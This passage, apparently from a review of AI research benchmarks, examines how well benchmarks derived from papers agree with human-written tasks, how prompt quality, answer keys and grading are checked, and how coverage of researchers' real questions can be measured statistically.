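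This doesn't prove that the paper-derived queries rank the agents wrongly, because the top five are within 0.033 of each other on 50 real queries and their order there could be partly luck. The result also depends on the measure. The five agents keep the same order when ranked by precision alone, except for one swap between neighbours, and τ is 0.8.

The paper-derived queries also look far harder than they probably are. PaperScout's F1 fell from 0.44 on the real queries to 0.13 on the paper-derived ones, but model judges rated the papers it found almost equally relevant for both sets (2.58 and 2.47). Pan and colleagues added these ratings because an answer key can omit relevant papers, as in *ReportBench*.

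A high correlation can also hide a large error about one model. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested how well models mark mathematical proofs, using both expert-graded and synthetic examples. The Pearson correlation between the two sets was 0.89, but DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with the correct marks much less on the synthetic examples than on the expert-graded ones. A developer who relied on the synthetic set would underestimate how well that model marks proofs.

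### What about research tasks?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from running the same models on both research tasks derived from papers and matching tasks that researchers wrote themselves. The PaperScout results come closest, but they cover only finding papers, which is one part of research.

Two other studies address part of the question. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) had researchers compare paper-derived search queries with human-written ones and pick the more realistic. Even realistic queries could still rank systems in a different order than human-written ones do. Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from two academic papers and found that the two sets ranked models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.91 for multiple choice and 0.97 for open-ended questions. Because a model wrote both sets, these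 correlations show that the method is consistent but don't show whether its questions match what a person would ask.

Prompts derived from papers have several features associated with poor agreement in other studies. The tasks are mostly open-ended, the systems under test are usually different language models, and people care most about the few top-ranked ones. Derived prompts may be less likely to be too easy, because much of the difficulty comes from the research itself rather than the generator model's wording. But a generator model that reads one paper may still write tasks with a single, tidy answer, as GPT-4o did when it wrote questions from one document at a time.

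A direct test could have researchers write tasks on a set of topics without seeing the derived prompts. It should include at least ten models of similar ability. It would also need two separate sets of human-written tasks, because even those won't agree perfectly. In Bommarito's study, the rank correlation between the two human-written collections was 0.96, so 0.87 for the generated documents was a little short of what was achievable. If two sets of human research tasks had a correlation of only 0.6 on closely matched models, 0.55 for derived prompts would be a good result.

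## How is the quality of each prompt checked?

Comparing a model-written benchmark with a human-written one can reveal that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which tasks are faulty. To find those, someone has to check the tasks one at a time. A good derived prompt is:

- Clear without the paper. "Explain the dip in the middle" means nothing to someone who hasn't read "Lost in the Middle".
- True to the paper's motivation. A prompt about making models accept longer inputs covers a related subject, but the researchers wanted to know how well models use the inputs they already accept.
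- Answerable with the resources given. An agent that can call a model only 50 times can't compare its accuracy at 20 positions, because it would have two or three questions for each.
- Gradable. "Discuss how models use long inputs" is so open that two careful graders could give the same response very different scores.

A prompt also must not reveal the answer, which requires separate tests. Most benchmark makers run quick checks on every task and have experts review only a sample.

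### Filters and reviewer models

The cheapest checks are simple programs, which can confirm that a prompt contains a cutoff date or that a dataset is still available. They can't check whether the prompt makes sense, so benchmark makers often use a second language model for that.

Goel and colleagues had Llama-4-Maverick write up to three research goals from each paper, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the best one. Claude checked each goal against five guidelines. The goal should test whether someone can come up with the paper's insight, include all necessary details, make sense on its own, pose a challenging open problem and avoid unnecessary hints. Another five guidelines covered the rubric. For example, each item should test something important, and an imperfect plan should have a realistic chance of failing it.

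On average, the machine learning goals met 91.7% of the guidelines before selection and 97.3% after. Some increase was almost guaranteed, because Claude's scores on these guidelines helped decide which goals to keep. Selection made little difference when the data was used for its main purpose, training models to write research plans. A small model trained on the selected goals met 29.7% of rubric items, compared with 28.8% for one trained without the selection, a difference about the size of the error bars. Selection might help a benchmark more, since a single bad task counts for more in a benchmark than in training data.

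Claude also graded a summary of the paper's own solution against the rubric. This check is useful because a rubric that the original study fails is probably too strict or doesn't fit the goal. But on a separate set of goals, the summaries met only 24.1% of the rubric items, less than the small model met after training. Goel and colleagues attribute the low score to important details missing from the summaries, which Llama-4-Maverick wrote. A low score could therefore come from a bad rubric or a bad summary. Having a person write out the original plan in full for a few papers would help distinguish these causes.

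The most systematic list of quality criteria comes from Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*. They built BenchMaker, a system that writes multiple-choice questions from a short description of the ability to test. It doesn't use papers, but most of its ten criteria would apply to derived prompts too:

| Group | Criterion | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | The question is well defined and its answer is correct | A model judge's rating |
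| | The question tests the intended ability | A model judge's rating |
| Diversity | Varied vocabulary | How evenly the questions use different words |
| | Varied meaning | Average distance between numerical representations of the questions |
| | Varied knowledge | How much the set of models that answer correctly changes between questions |
| Difficulty | Accurate difficulty labels | Correlation between the labels and models' error rates |
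| | Hard enough for advanced models | Average error rate on the hardest questions |
| Whole benchmark | Agreement with a human-written benchmark | Correlation between models' scores on the two |
| | Stability when the description changes wording | Correlation between scores on the two versions |
| | Efficiency | Time and money per question |

By these measures, BenchMaker did well. Its questions cost about half a cent each, and the scores of 12 models on them had a Pearson correlation of 0.967 with the same models' scores on MMLU-Pro. However, only the two credibility criteria involve checking whether each question is sound, and both depend on a model judge.

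To test the judge, Yuan and colleagues gave it questions from the established MATH benchmark and assumed that all of them were sound. The judge should therefore have rated them equally, but it rated harder questions lower on correctness, meaning whether a question is well defined and has a correct answer. It wrote longer analyses of harder questions, which seemed to give it more chances to make a mistake. Longer analyses also raised its other rating, which measures how well a question tests the intended ability. The researchers corrected for both effects statistically, but the correction adjusts only a benchmark's average rating, not the ratings of individual questions, so a filter that discards every task with a low correctness rating could still remove too many hard ones.

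They also checked 80 questions by hand and found six faulty ones, three with the wrong answer marked as correct and three with no correct option. The model judge flagged three of these six, along with two questions that had no fault. These numbers are too small to estimate well how often the judge misses faults or how often its warnings are wrong.

A fault rate of 7.5% (6 out of 80) does limited damage if the faults are neutral. If K is the share of faulty questions and two models do equally well on those, then

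observed gap = (1 − K) × true gap.

If 7.5% of the questions were faulty, a true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to 9.25. If a quarter were faulty, it would shrink to 7.5, and the test would need nearly twice as many questions to detect it. These figures assume that faults affect both models equally, but often they don't. A wrong answer in the key can favour the model that wrote it, which can change the ranking.

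### What the experts checked

Expert review costs far more, so it usually covers a small sample. It also tends to cover something other than the prompt:

| Benchmark | Reviewers | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FIRE-Bench* | Human annotators (number not reported) | Question trees from 5 papers | 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5 on each criterion |
| *Idea2Plan* | 8 PhD students and researchers | Extracted plans and rubrics, one paper each | 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5 on each section |
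| Research goals, Goel and colleagues | 25 machine learning experts, three per goal | Rubrics for 100 goals | 4.3 out of 5 for the average item |
| BenchMaker | Its makers | 80 questions and their answers | 7.5% faulty |
| *ReportBench* | 4 research experts | The field assigned to each of its 100 papers | Validated, with no figures |

For *ReportBench*, Li and colleagues had a model sort the papers into fields such as healthcare and transportation, and experts reviewed the sorting. The review did not cover the prompts themselves, and a prompt can be unclear or misrepresent its survey even if its field label is right.

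The *FIRE-Bench* annotators came closest to checking the prompts, because the questions in the trees become the prompts. They rated whether the questions reflected the paper's aims, whether the tree included all the key experiments, invented nothing and had a logical structure, and whether each conclusion matched its question. These criteria measure how faithful the tree is to the paper, not whether someone without the paper would understand the question or could answer it with the resources given.

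Five papers is also a very small sample. If n randomly chosen tasks contain no serious faults, the true share of faulty tasks could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is 45% for five papers and 3% for 100. Despite the near-perfect ratings, some tasks could therefore still have answer keys that fit their questions poorly, as the one on racial bias in medicine does.

The *Idea2Plan* experts each chose a paper from their own area, read the plan that o4-mini had extracted from it, and rated the plan's accuracy. They then read the research idea and rated whether the rubric covered the essential parts of a plan for it. They did not rate the idea itself, although the idea is the prompt. Huang and colleagues cite four of the eight papers as coming from other conferences and four as preprints, so the experts seem to have tested the procedure on papers outside the benchmark.

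The lowest ratings were for the rubric sections that matter most, those on methods and on the introduction. Both averaged 4.0, which the scale defines as acceptable with some issues, while the ethics section averaged 4.75. With eight raters, the margin of error for the methods section is about 0.8, so its true average could be close to 3, which the guidelines call "average".

Goel and colleagues ran a much larger study, in which experts had 45 minutes for each goal and spent 225 hours in total. For each goal, the experts compared two plans, then rated the importance of each of the ten rubric items. A rating of 4 means the item is probably necessary for a good plan, while a 3 means it is a sensible design choice but a good plan could do something else. The experts rated 84% of the items 4 or higher.

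This is the best evidence that a model can extract reasonable grading criteria from papers. The goals are less well tested, because the experts took them as given when judging whether the items suited them. The experts didn't need to have read the source papers, so they couldn't judge whether a goal reflected the problem the original researchers had faced.

Expert ratings need checking too. After a pilot in which one annotator used a language model to do the work, the researchers hid instructions in white text in the guidelines, such as one to include an odd phrase in the answer. Anyone who pasted the guidelines into a chatbot would also paste the hidden instructions.

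Two experts could check the prompts more directly. One, who hasn't read the paper, would restate the task and describe what evidence would answer it. The other would compare this description with the paper. If the first expert describes a different problem from the paper's, the prompt is unclear or unfaithful. Neither expert would have to rate the prompt's quality numerically.

### Trial runs

Having agents attempt a task is a better test of its feasibility than an expert's judgment, which can be wrong. For *NatureBench*, such attempts led to the removal of 45 tasks that had passed every earlier review.

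The extra *FIRE-Bench* tasks on computer vision and neural networks show why resources matter. Wang and colleagues chose their original 30 papers partly because the experiments could run within 24 hours, but agents had only 60 minutes for the extra tasks. On the five neural network tasks, the agent framework OpenHands, running GPT-5, exceeded this limit three times and scored zero on three tasks, presumably the same ones. One of these three tasks was about whether different networks learn examples in the same order, and OpenHands scored 77 out of 100 on it with the weaker o4-mini. GPT-5's zero on that task probably has more to do with time than with research ability.

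Trial runs can also measure difficulty better than a model can predict it. When BenchMaker's developers asked GPT-4o mini to write general knowledge questions at set levels of difficulty, the levels barely correlated with how often other models got the questions wrong (0.02). Asking the model to rate the finished questions raised the correlation only to 0.09. Having the model answer each question several times, and counting how often its answers differed from the answer key, raised the correlation to 0.42.

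Benchmark makers can test whether a task is gradable by having people and models grade the same responses. For *Idea2Plan*, people graded ten plans, and o4-mini's grades matched theirs closely, with an F1 of 0.91 compared with 0.49 for random guessing. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.89 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

The rubrics from Goel and colleagues were much harder to apply consistently. Model judges agreed with experts on only 22% to 49% of the items that experts marked as satisfied, compared with 89% to 98% of those marked as not satisfied. Both had instructions to fail an item if the relevant part of the plan had any weakness, but the experts tended to accept imperfect attempts. *Idea2Plan* mostly checks whether a plan includes specific elements, which is easier to grade but reveals less about whether the plan would work.

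A grading check can score well and still contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared how a person and a model split agents' conclusions into claims, and found an F1 of 0.89. In one of their examples, from "Lost in the Middle", the person listed a slight recovery in accuracy at the end of the input, while the model listed a recommendation to put key content at the beginning. The researchers counted these as a match and gave the model full marks, but the recommendation leaves out the recovery, which is half of the U-shaped accuracy pattern.

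### Difficulty and discrimination

Once several models have attempted a benchmark, their scores can help to identify suspicious tasks. Test designers commonly use two statistics. A task's difficulty is the share of models that succeed at it, so a higher number means an easier task. Its discrimination is how much more often stronger models succeed than weaker ones:

D = (success rate of the stronger half) − (success rate of the weaker half).

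D runs from −1 to 1. A task that only the stronger models can do has a D of 1, and a task that every model passes or every model fails has a D of 0. A negative D means the weaker models do better, which can be a sign of a wrong answer key or a misleading prompt.

Wang and colleagues publish the average score of four agents on every task, which is enough for a small example. The table counts a score of at least 50 as a success and lists the agents from weakest to strongest overall:

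| Task | OpenHands with o4-mini | OpenHands with GPT-5 | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Share that succeed | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lost in the Middle" | 57.0 | 71.1 | 91.7 | 60.1 | 100% | 0 |
| Reasoning biases of models given a persona | 18.5 | 17.4 | 57.0 | 54.8 | 50% | 1 |
| Effect of the order of premises | 72.5 | 79.6 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 75% | −0.5 |
| Consistency of models' values | 51.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 42.1 | 50% | −1 |
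| Racial bias in medicine | 34.2 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0% | 0 |

The persona task separates the stronger pair from the weaker pair perfectly. The task on models' values seems to do the reverse, but this depends on the success threshold. If the threshold is 40 instead of 50, all four agents succeed and D is 0.

The negative D for the order of premises may be due to chance. Claude Code's average of 33.3 comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, so it must have scored 100 once and zero twice. If one of the zeros had been 100, its average would have been 66.7 and D would have been 0.

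No agent succeeded on 13 of the 30 tasks and every agent succeeded on four, so these 17 tasks have a D of 0 by definition. Of the other 13, nine have a positive D, two have a D of 0 and two have a negative D. Fewer than a third of the tasks therefore favour the stronger agents when only successes are counted. The scores contain more information than these counts, because agents that all score below 50 can still differ.

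A task may have no passing attempts because it is hard or because it is faulty. When BenchMaker's developers added two steps to catch wrong answers in the key, the average error rate on the hardest questions fell from 63% to 52%, probably because some questions had seemed hard only because of these errors.

There is some evidence that failures on *FIRE-Bench* reflect real difficulty. Wang and colleagues rated each task by how much experimental design, control of confounding factors and analysis it required, without using the agents' scores. No agent succeeded on any of the 11 tasks they rated hard, while at least one succeeded on each of the seven they rated easy. This doesn't show that every hard task is valid, because complicated studies also give the generator model more opportunities to pair a question with the wrong finding, and the racial bias task is one of the 11.

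The bigger problem is that four agents are far too few to estimate D reliably. If two of the four succeed by luck, D is 1 or −1 a third of the time. Even with 20 models and a success rate of about 50%, D has a margin of error of about 0.44. Three of the four *FIRE-Bench* agents also use models from one company, and two of those use GPT-5, so their mistakes are probably related. More runs per model would reduce the effect of luck on each score but would not add models to the sample.

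D is also partly circular, because the same 30 tasks determine which agents count as stronger. Leaving a task out of the ranking used to calculate its own D avoids the most direct circularity, but it doesn't help if many tasks share a flaw that favours the same agents.

With so few models, the statistics are useful for deciding which tasks a person should reread first, but they are a poor basis for deleting tasks automatically. A strong model may fail a good task because of a real weakness, and removing every such task would make the current top models look better than they are.

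### Is the source paper a fair answer key?

A prompt can pass all these checks and still have an unfair answer key. In *ReportBench*, reports cite far fewer works than the source surveys do, which keeps recall low however good the citations are. For any one report, recall depends on precision and length:

recall = precision × (works cited / references in the survey).

The table gives the average figures for three systems, with limits based on the surveys' average of 153 references:

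| System | Works cited | Highest possible recall | Actual recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 6.5% | 3.3% | 38.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 21% | 3.6% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools | 4.3 | 2.8% | 1.0% | 26.9% |

OpenAI's agent reached about half of its limit and Gemini's about a sixth. Their recall is nearly the same, but Gemini's agent cited three times as many works. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues limited it to five uses of its search and reading tools, which is very few for surveying a field.

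One fairer method would be to group the survey's references by the point they support and give credit for a point if the report cites any reference in its group. If 153 references supported 40 points, a report with ten citations, each supporting a different point, could cover a quarter of them. Another method would be to score one published survey's references against those of another on the same topic. If experts matched each other only 40% of the time, an agent's precision of 38.5% would be close to theirs.

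Using a single finding as the answer key can be as unfair as using a single reference list, because an agent might study a different model, use a better control and reach a different conclusion. Wang and colleagues tried to measure how often this happened by sorting the claims that didn't match the paper. Depending on the agent, between 4.5% and 10.9% of these claims were plausible alternatives. Most of the others contradicted the paper or had nothing to do with the question.

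These figures probably understate the problem. A claim counts as contradictory if it conflicts with the reported finding, even if the agent's experiment was sound. A flawless study that found no racial bias in GPT-3.5's predictions would count as contradictory, not as an alternative. To find out how often the key is unfair, someone would have to judge the quality of the agents' experiments without knowing what the paper found.

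Rubrics are meant to solve this by testing for what any good response needs. *Idea2Plan* instructs the generator model to accept equivalents. For example, a question about related literature asks whether a plan cites a particular paper "or similar work" on the same topic. Datasets and models appear in brackets as examples, and the grader is told not to require them.

The generator model doesn't always separate what is essential from what the paper happened to do. For the goal from Goel and colleagues about improving tool documentation, one rubric item requires the system to decide when to stop editing by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation. That method is reasonable, but a plan could just as well have it stop when models no longer get better at using the tools. Experts rated 16% of items below 4, which amounts to one or two items per ten-item rubric, and a sound plan could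 lose points on each of them.

Rubrics also tend to reward length, since a longer plan is more likely to mention what the items cover. Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer during training and had to limit them to 750 words. In *Idea2Plan*, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher when they could write more, though GPT-5 still had the highest score when Huang and colleagues limited the length.

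Benchmark makers could also use several answer keys. They could collect papers that studied the same question in different ways and accept an agent's finding if a paper with a similar design supports it. For the racial bias task, one key could cover studies that remove existing racial cues from the notes and another could cover studies that leave them in. This takes more work and is possible only for questions that several groups have studied. It also makes guessing easier. If one key includes an effect and another includes none, an agent could match one of them without running an experiment, so the grader would have to check that the agent's own data support its conclusion.

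## Do the prompts cover the questions that researchers face?

Coverage is how fully and evenly a set of prompts represents the intended questions. Even if every prompt in a benchmark is clear, fair and answerable, the set can leave out most of what researchers do. A benchmark made from papers loses coverage because much research never becomes a paper and most papers can't be turned into tasks.

### Research that never becomes a paper

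A benchmark built from papers has few tasks where the right answer is "no effect" or "this isn't worth pursuing". Researchers publish null results less often than positive ones, and they rarely publish anything about projects that failed or questions they dropped. "Lost in the Middle" reports that accuracy depends on where the relevant document appears. If accuracy had been the same everywhere, the researchers might have written only a short note about it, or nothing at all.

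Papers also leave out most routine work, such as finding out why a program crashed or adding a row to a table. A single published experiment can involve dozens of these smaller jobs, and researchers may well want an AI system's help with them.

The question in a paper isn't always the one the researchers started with. For example, a team might want to know whether extra training helps a model use long inputs. The training makes no difference, but the team notices that accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in the input, and its paper presents this as the question from the beginning. A generator model that reads the paper will write a prompt about position and leave out the original question and the decision to abandon it, which the paper may not mention.

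Published ideas have also usually worked well enough in practice to be published. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. Reviewers' scores fell significantly more after execution for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas, and on many measures the experts' ideas then scored higher. A promising idea can therefore turn out badly, and researchers have to choose between ideas before they know which ones will. A set of published papers contains few of the ideas that turned out badly. *TASTE* is less exposed to this problem because it starts from proposals, though experienced researchers had already decided that those proposals were worth writing.

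### From thousands of papers to a few tasks

Garikaparthi and colleagues turned five papers into test tasks for *ResearchGym*, choosing from 1,387 candidates that leading conferences had already singled out.

GPT-5 read each paper and recorded details such as whether the code was public and how much graphics memory the experiments needed. Automatic filters then removed surveys, theory and analysis papers, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed more than 24 gigabytes. This left 90 papers, or 6.5% of the original set.

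The researchers assessed these 90 papers by hand. They rejected one because its data exceeded 300 gigabytes and required an application, and another because it measured speed and memory use on one device, so its results would not carry over to other hardware. They also dropped some papers that improved on earlier methods by only a point or two, although the published gains in two of the five final tasks are about that small.

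"Lost in the Middle" would have failed the automatic filters because it analyses how models behave and doesn't propose a better method. *FIRE-Bench* selects that kind of paper, so one benchmark can fill a gap in another, though neither covers theory.

*AutoResearchEval*'s selection of 100 tasks from 5,878 candidate papers is harder to follow. Fei and colleagues first dropped papers that yielded fewer than 200 characters of readable text, then applied their filters for wet-lab work, private data and single lookups. By the end, two of the nine fields had no tasks left. Fei and colleagues don't report how many papers remained after each intermediate step, so readers can't tell which filter removed the most.

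The 100 tasks also combine two selections. The 70 open-ended tasks come from papers published in 2024 or later. The 30 tasks with a numerical target follow an earlier benchmark's selection, and ten of them come from papers published between 2019 and 2023. Fei and colleagues cite *NatureBench* as the model for building these tasks, but *NatureBench* draws on ten Nature-family journals from 2022 to 2025. Only nine of the 30 tasks match those journals and years, and another two have no recorded source. At least 19 must have come from somewhere else, and their papers may not have been among the 5,878 candidates. If only the 70 open-ended tasks came from those candidates, the process kept 1.2% of them.

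*NatureBench* kept 90 of about 5,500 papers, or 1.6%. Its filters accept only papers that claim the best result so far on a quality measure that a program can calculate, so every task comes from a reported success.

Each filter is reasonable for a test that agents have to run and someone has to grade. Together, though, they exclude many kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Why it drops out | Where |
|---|---|---|
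| Theory and proofs | Grading would need expert judgement | *ResearchGym*, *NatureBench* |
| Analysis of existing methods | There is no score to beat | *ResearchGym* |
| Wet-lab experiments | An agent can't carry them out | *AutoResearchEval*, *NatureBench* |
| Studies with private data | An agent can't get the data | All three |
| Work that needs a lot of computing power | It would exceed the time or memory limit | *ResearchGym* |
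| Improvements in speed or cost | The main measure has to be quality | *NatureBench* |

*AutoResearchEval* may also leave out studies that only confirm earlier findings. The model is instructed to leave the form's "tension" field blank for these studies, and without a tension, an open-ended prompt has no open question.

Requiring a numerical target narrows the selection further. Fei and colleagues labelled every task by the kind of contribution its paper makes. All 30 tasks with a numerical target come from papers that extend a finding to new conditions, correct a method or make an incremental advance. Papers that explain a mechanism, resolve a contradiction or overturn a consensus are used only for open-ended tasks, which are harder to grade.

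### Measuring coverage

The simplest way to measure coverage is to fix a list of categories in advance and count how many have at least one prompt. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 207 specific requirements that can arise in research, such as those involved in designing an experiment or writing up results. Its tasks cover 150 of them, or 72%. The count is easy to understand and shows which categories on the list have no prompts. But a category with one prompt counts as much as a category with 50, and the count misses any categories that the list's makers didn't think of.

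Embeddings avoid the need for categories, because they place prompts with similar meanings close together. The average distance between pairs of prompts then measures how varied the set is. However, 50 prompts about protein folding and 50 about monetary policy would have a high average distance and cover only two subjects. With a sample of real questions to compare against, one can instead calculate

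G = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ d(qⱼ, xᵢ),

where q₁ to qₘ are the real questions, the xᵢ are the prompts, and d is the distance between two texts. G is the average distance from a real question to the nearest prompt. The questions with the largest distances show where the gaps are, though differences in wording can also push texts apart.

A third measure is the effective number of topics, which takes account of how evenly the prompts are distributed. If pₖ is the share of prompts in category k, the effective number is

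N = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the distribution, which is highest when all the shares are equal. For 100 prompts divided evenly among ten fields, each share is 0.1, the entropy is ln 10, and N is exactly 10. Now suppose that 60 prompts are in one field and the other 40 are divided evenly among the remaining nine. The entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln(0.4/9) ≈ 0.31 + 1.25, or about 1.55,

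and N is about 4.7. Both sets include all ten fields, so a simple count of categories would treat them as equally good.

By this measure, the open-ended tasks in *AutoResearchEval* are well balanced across fields. Each of the seven fields has between 7 and 15 tasks, which gives 6.8 effective fields out of a possible 7. But the result depends on the categories used. The same 70 tasks are much less balanced by journal, since 21 of them come from *Nature Communications*. Some field labels are also odd, such as geophysics for a task about repairing brain-imaging data and scientific computing for one about AI in orthopaedics.

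### A varied set can be unrepresentative

A set of prompts with a high effective number is varied, but it may not match what researchers ask. Suppose 60% of researchers' questions concern physics and the rest are divided evenly among nine other fields. A benchmark with ten prompts per field has the highest possible effective number, but only 10% of its prompts concern physics.

One measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance between the benchmark's distribution P and the target distribution Q:

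TVD = ½ Σₖ |P(k) − Q(k)|.

The TVD is the share of prompts that would have to move to another category for the two distributions to match. For the even benchmark it is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so half the prompts would have to move. A benchmark with 60 prompts in biology and the rest divided evenly would have a TVD of 0.56. Its N would be 4.7, the same as the target's, even though it would concentrate on the wrong field.

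Balancing the fields, as Li and colleagues tried to do for *ReportBench*, can therefore make a benchmark less representative. A balanced benchmark is still useful for comparing performance across fields, and its scores can be reweighted if the target shares are known. A model that scores 70 in physics and 40 in every other field would average 43 on the balanced benchmark, but 58 if physics counted for 60%. Reweighting can't help with a category that has no prompts, such as theory in *ResearchGym*.

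The harder problem is that nobody has a complete list of researchers' questions to use as the target. Benchmark makers in general rarely draw their items at random from a defined set of possible tasks. Bean and colleagues recorded how the makers of 445 benchmarks, from papers published up to 2024, chose their items:

| Sampling method | Used at least partly | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a range of tasks and choose items within it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
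| Criterion: keep the items that meet set rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: use data that is easy to get | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define a range of tasks and draw items at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling is unclear. In one passage, Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% used only this method and another 27.0% used it in part, which add up to 39.3%, but in another passage they give 27.0% as the total. Their other percentages are also approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

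Their example of the risk in convenience sampling is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles larger ones. Questions taken from papers have a similar bias, because researchers chose ones that they could answer and publish.

Most benchmarks derived from papers use criterion sampling, which means their makers include only papers that meet rules about dates, data and computing power. Drawing at random from the papers that qualify doesn't undo this selection. *Idea2Plan*, for example, samples at random from papers that one conference selected, so its sample can represent those papers and still be a poor guide to machine learning research in general.

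### Do models narrow the range of ideas?

The choice of papers leaves out some of the questions that researchers face, and a generator model could leave out more if it tends to frame different problems in the same way. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) found in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* that models strongly tended to do this when they came up with research ideas.

One study used 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed new ideas. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the models' ideas and the papers' ideas into seven types of motivation and seven types of method.

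Chen and colleagues report entropy as a fraction h of its maximum. With seven categories, the effective number is 7ʰ, which gives the last two rows of this table:

| | Human papers | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas motivated by a need to connect separate work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Ideas whose main method is to combine or unify existing work | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Effective number of motivations | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
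| Effective number of methods | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

The models' ideas weren't necessarily poor. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identified the underlying problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and the human papers 2.56. The narrowness appears only across many ideas. GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V4 each had two versions in the main test, and in all three cases the larger version had the narrower range of motivations.

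The set-up probably exaggerates the difference. The models were instructed to find gaps across the papers they received, which encouraged them to connect those papers. The original researchers had no such instructions and could draw on anything they knew. The human ideas also come from published papers, so they leave out ideas that researchers considered but didn't publish. Two authors mostly agreed with GPT-5.4 mini's labels when they checked them, but they did so on the same 150 papers they had used to refine the categories.

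The study bears only indirectly on derived prompts, because its models had to invent ideas, whereas a generator model works from a paper that already has a subject and a finding. Varied source papers should therefore lead to varied prompts, but the generator model still frames each problem. For example, when it fills in the "tension" for *AutoResearchEval*, it could describe a puzzling measurement as a failure to connect two bodies of research. To check for this, one could sort the source papers and the derived prompts into the same seven types of motivation and calculate the TVD between them. If 12% of the papers but 30% of the prompts were about connecting separate work, the generator model would be narrowing the range.

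### Tasks from real research sessions

*ARE-bench*, released in November 2026, draws its tasks from researchers' sessions with AI agents rather than from finished papers. Lin and colleagues recruited researchers who had used agents in their own projects and collected the session records and project files. Each of the 75 tasks begins at a real request partway through a session. For example, one task starts at the 31st of 42 requests, when the researcher wanted to restructure a paper.

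The tested agent receives the request, a summary of earlier instructions that still apply, and the files as they were when the request was made. There are 41 files on average, and they can include material that papers leave out, such as outdated drafts and the remains of failed attempts. The tasks cover seven stages of research, from surveying the literature to writing up.

The grading also covers whether the agent respects decisions that the researcher has already made, which a prompt derived from a paper would usually miss. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that trains a model. Two attempts got the training running again, but one met all 20 checklist items and the other met only 16, because it had changed calculations that a reference paper in the project files required.

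Such failures were common. When Lin and colleagues counted only the explicit deliverables and general professional standards, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each passed about 69% of the tasks. When they added requirements from earlier in the session and the project files, the three models passed 40%, 32% and 28%. The models would have looked equally good on a benchmark that starts every task from a clean folder.

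Rankings also changed between stages. Kimi K3 came third of seven models on coding, where it passed 74% of the tasks, and last on writing, where it passed 47%. The exact positions are uncertain because each of those stages appears in only about 30 tasks, but a benchmark that covers only one stage could favour a different model from one that covers them all.

*ARE-bench* has selection effects of its own. Lin and colleagues kept a request only if it was medium or high difficulty, they could reconstruct what the researcher wanted, and they could check the outcome from the record. This tends to exclude easy requests and open-ended discussions. They also discarded starting points whose files they couldn't restore. Wet-lab work is probably rare too, since the sessions took place on a computer.

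The researchers had also chosen to work with an agent and agreed to share their projects. Their requests show what such people ask agents to do, which may differ from the questions they discuss with colleagues or work out alone. The benchmark's 75 tasks are too few to estimate how common each kind of request is. A much larger sample of sessions, including the easy requests, could provide the target distribution that benchmarks derived from papers lack.
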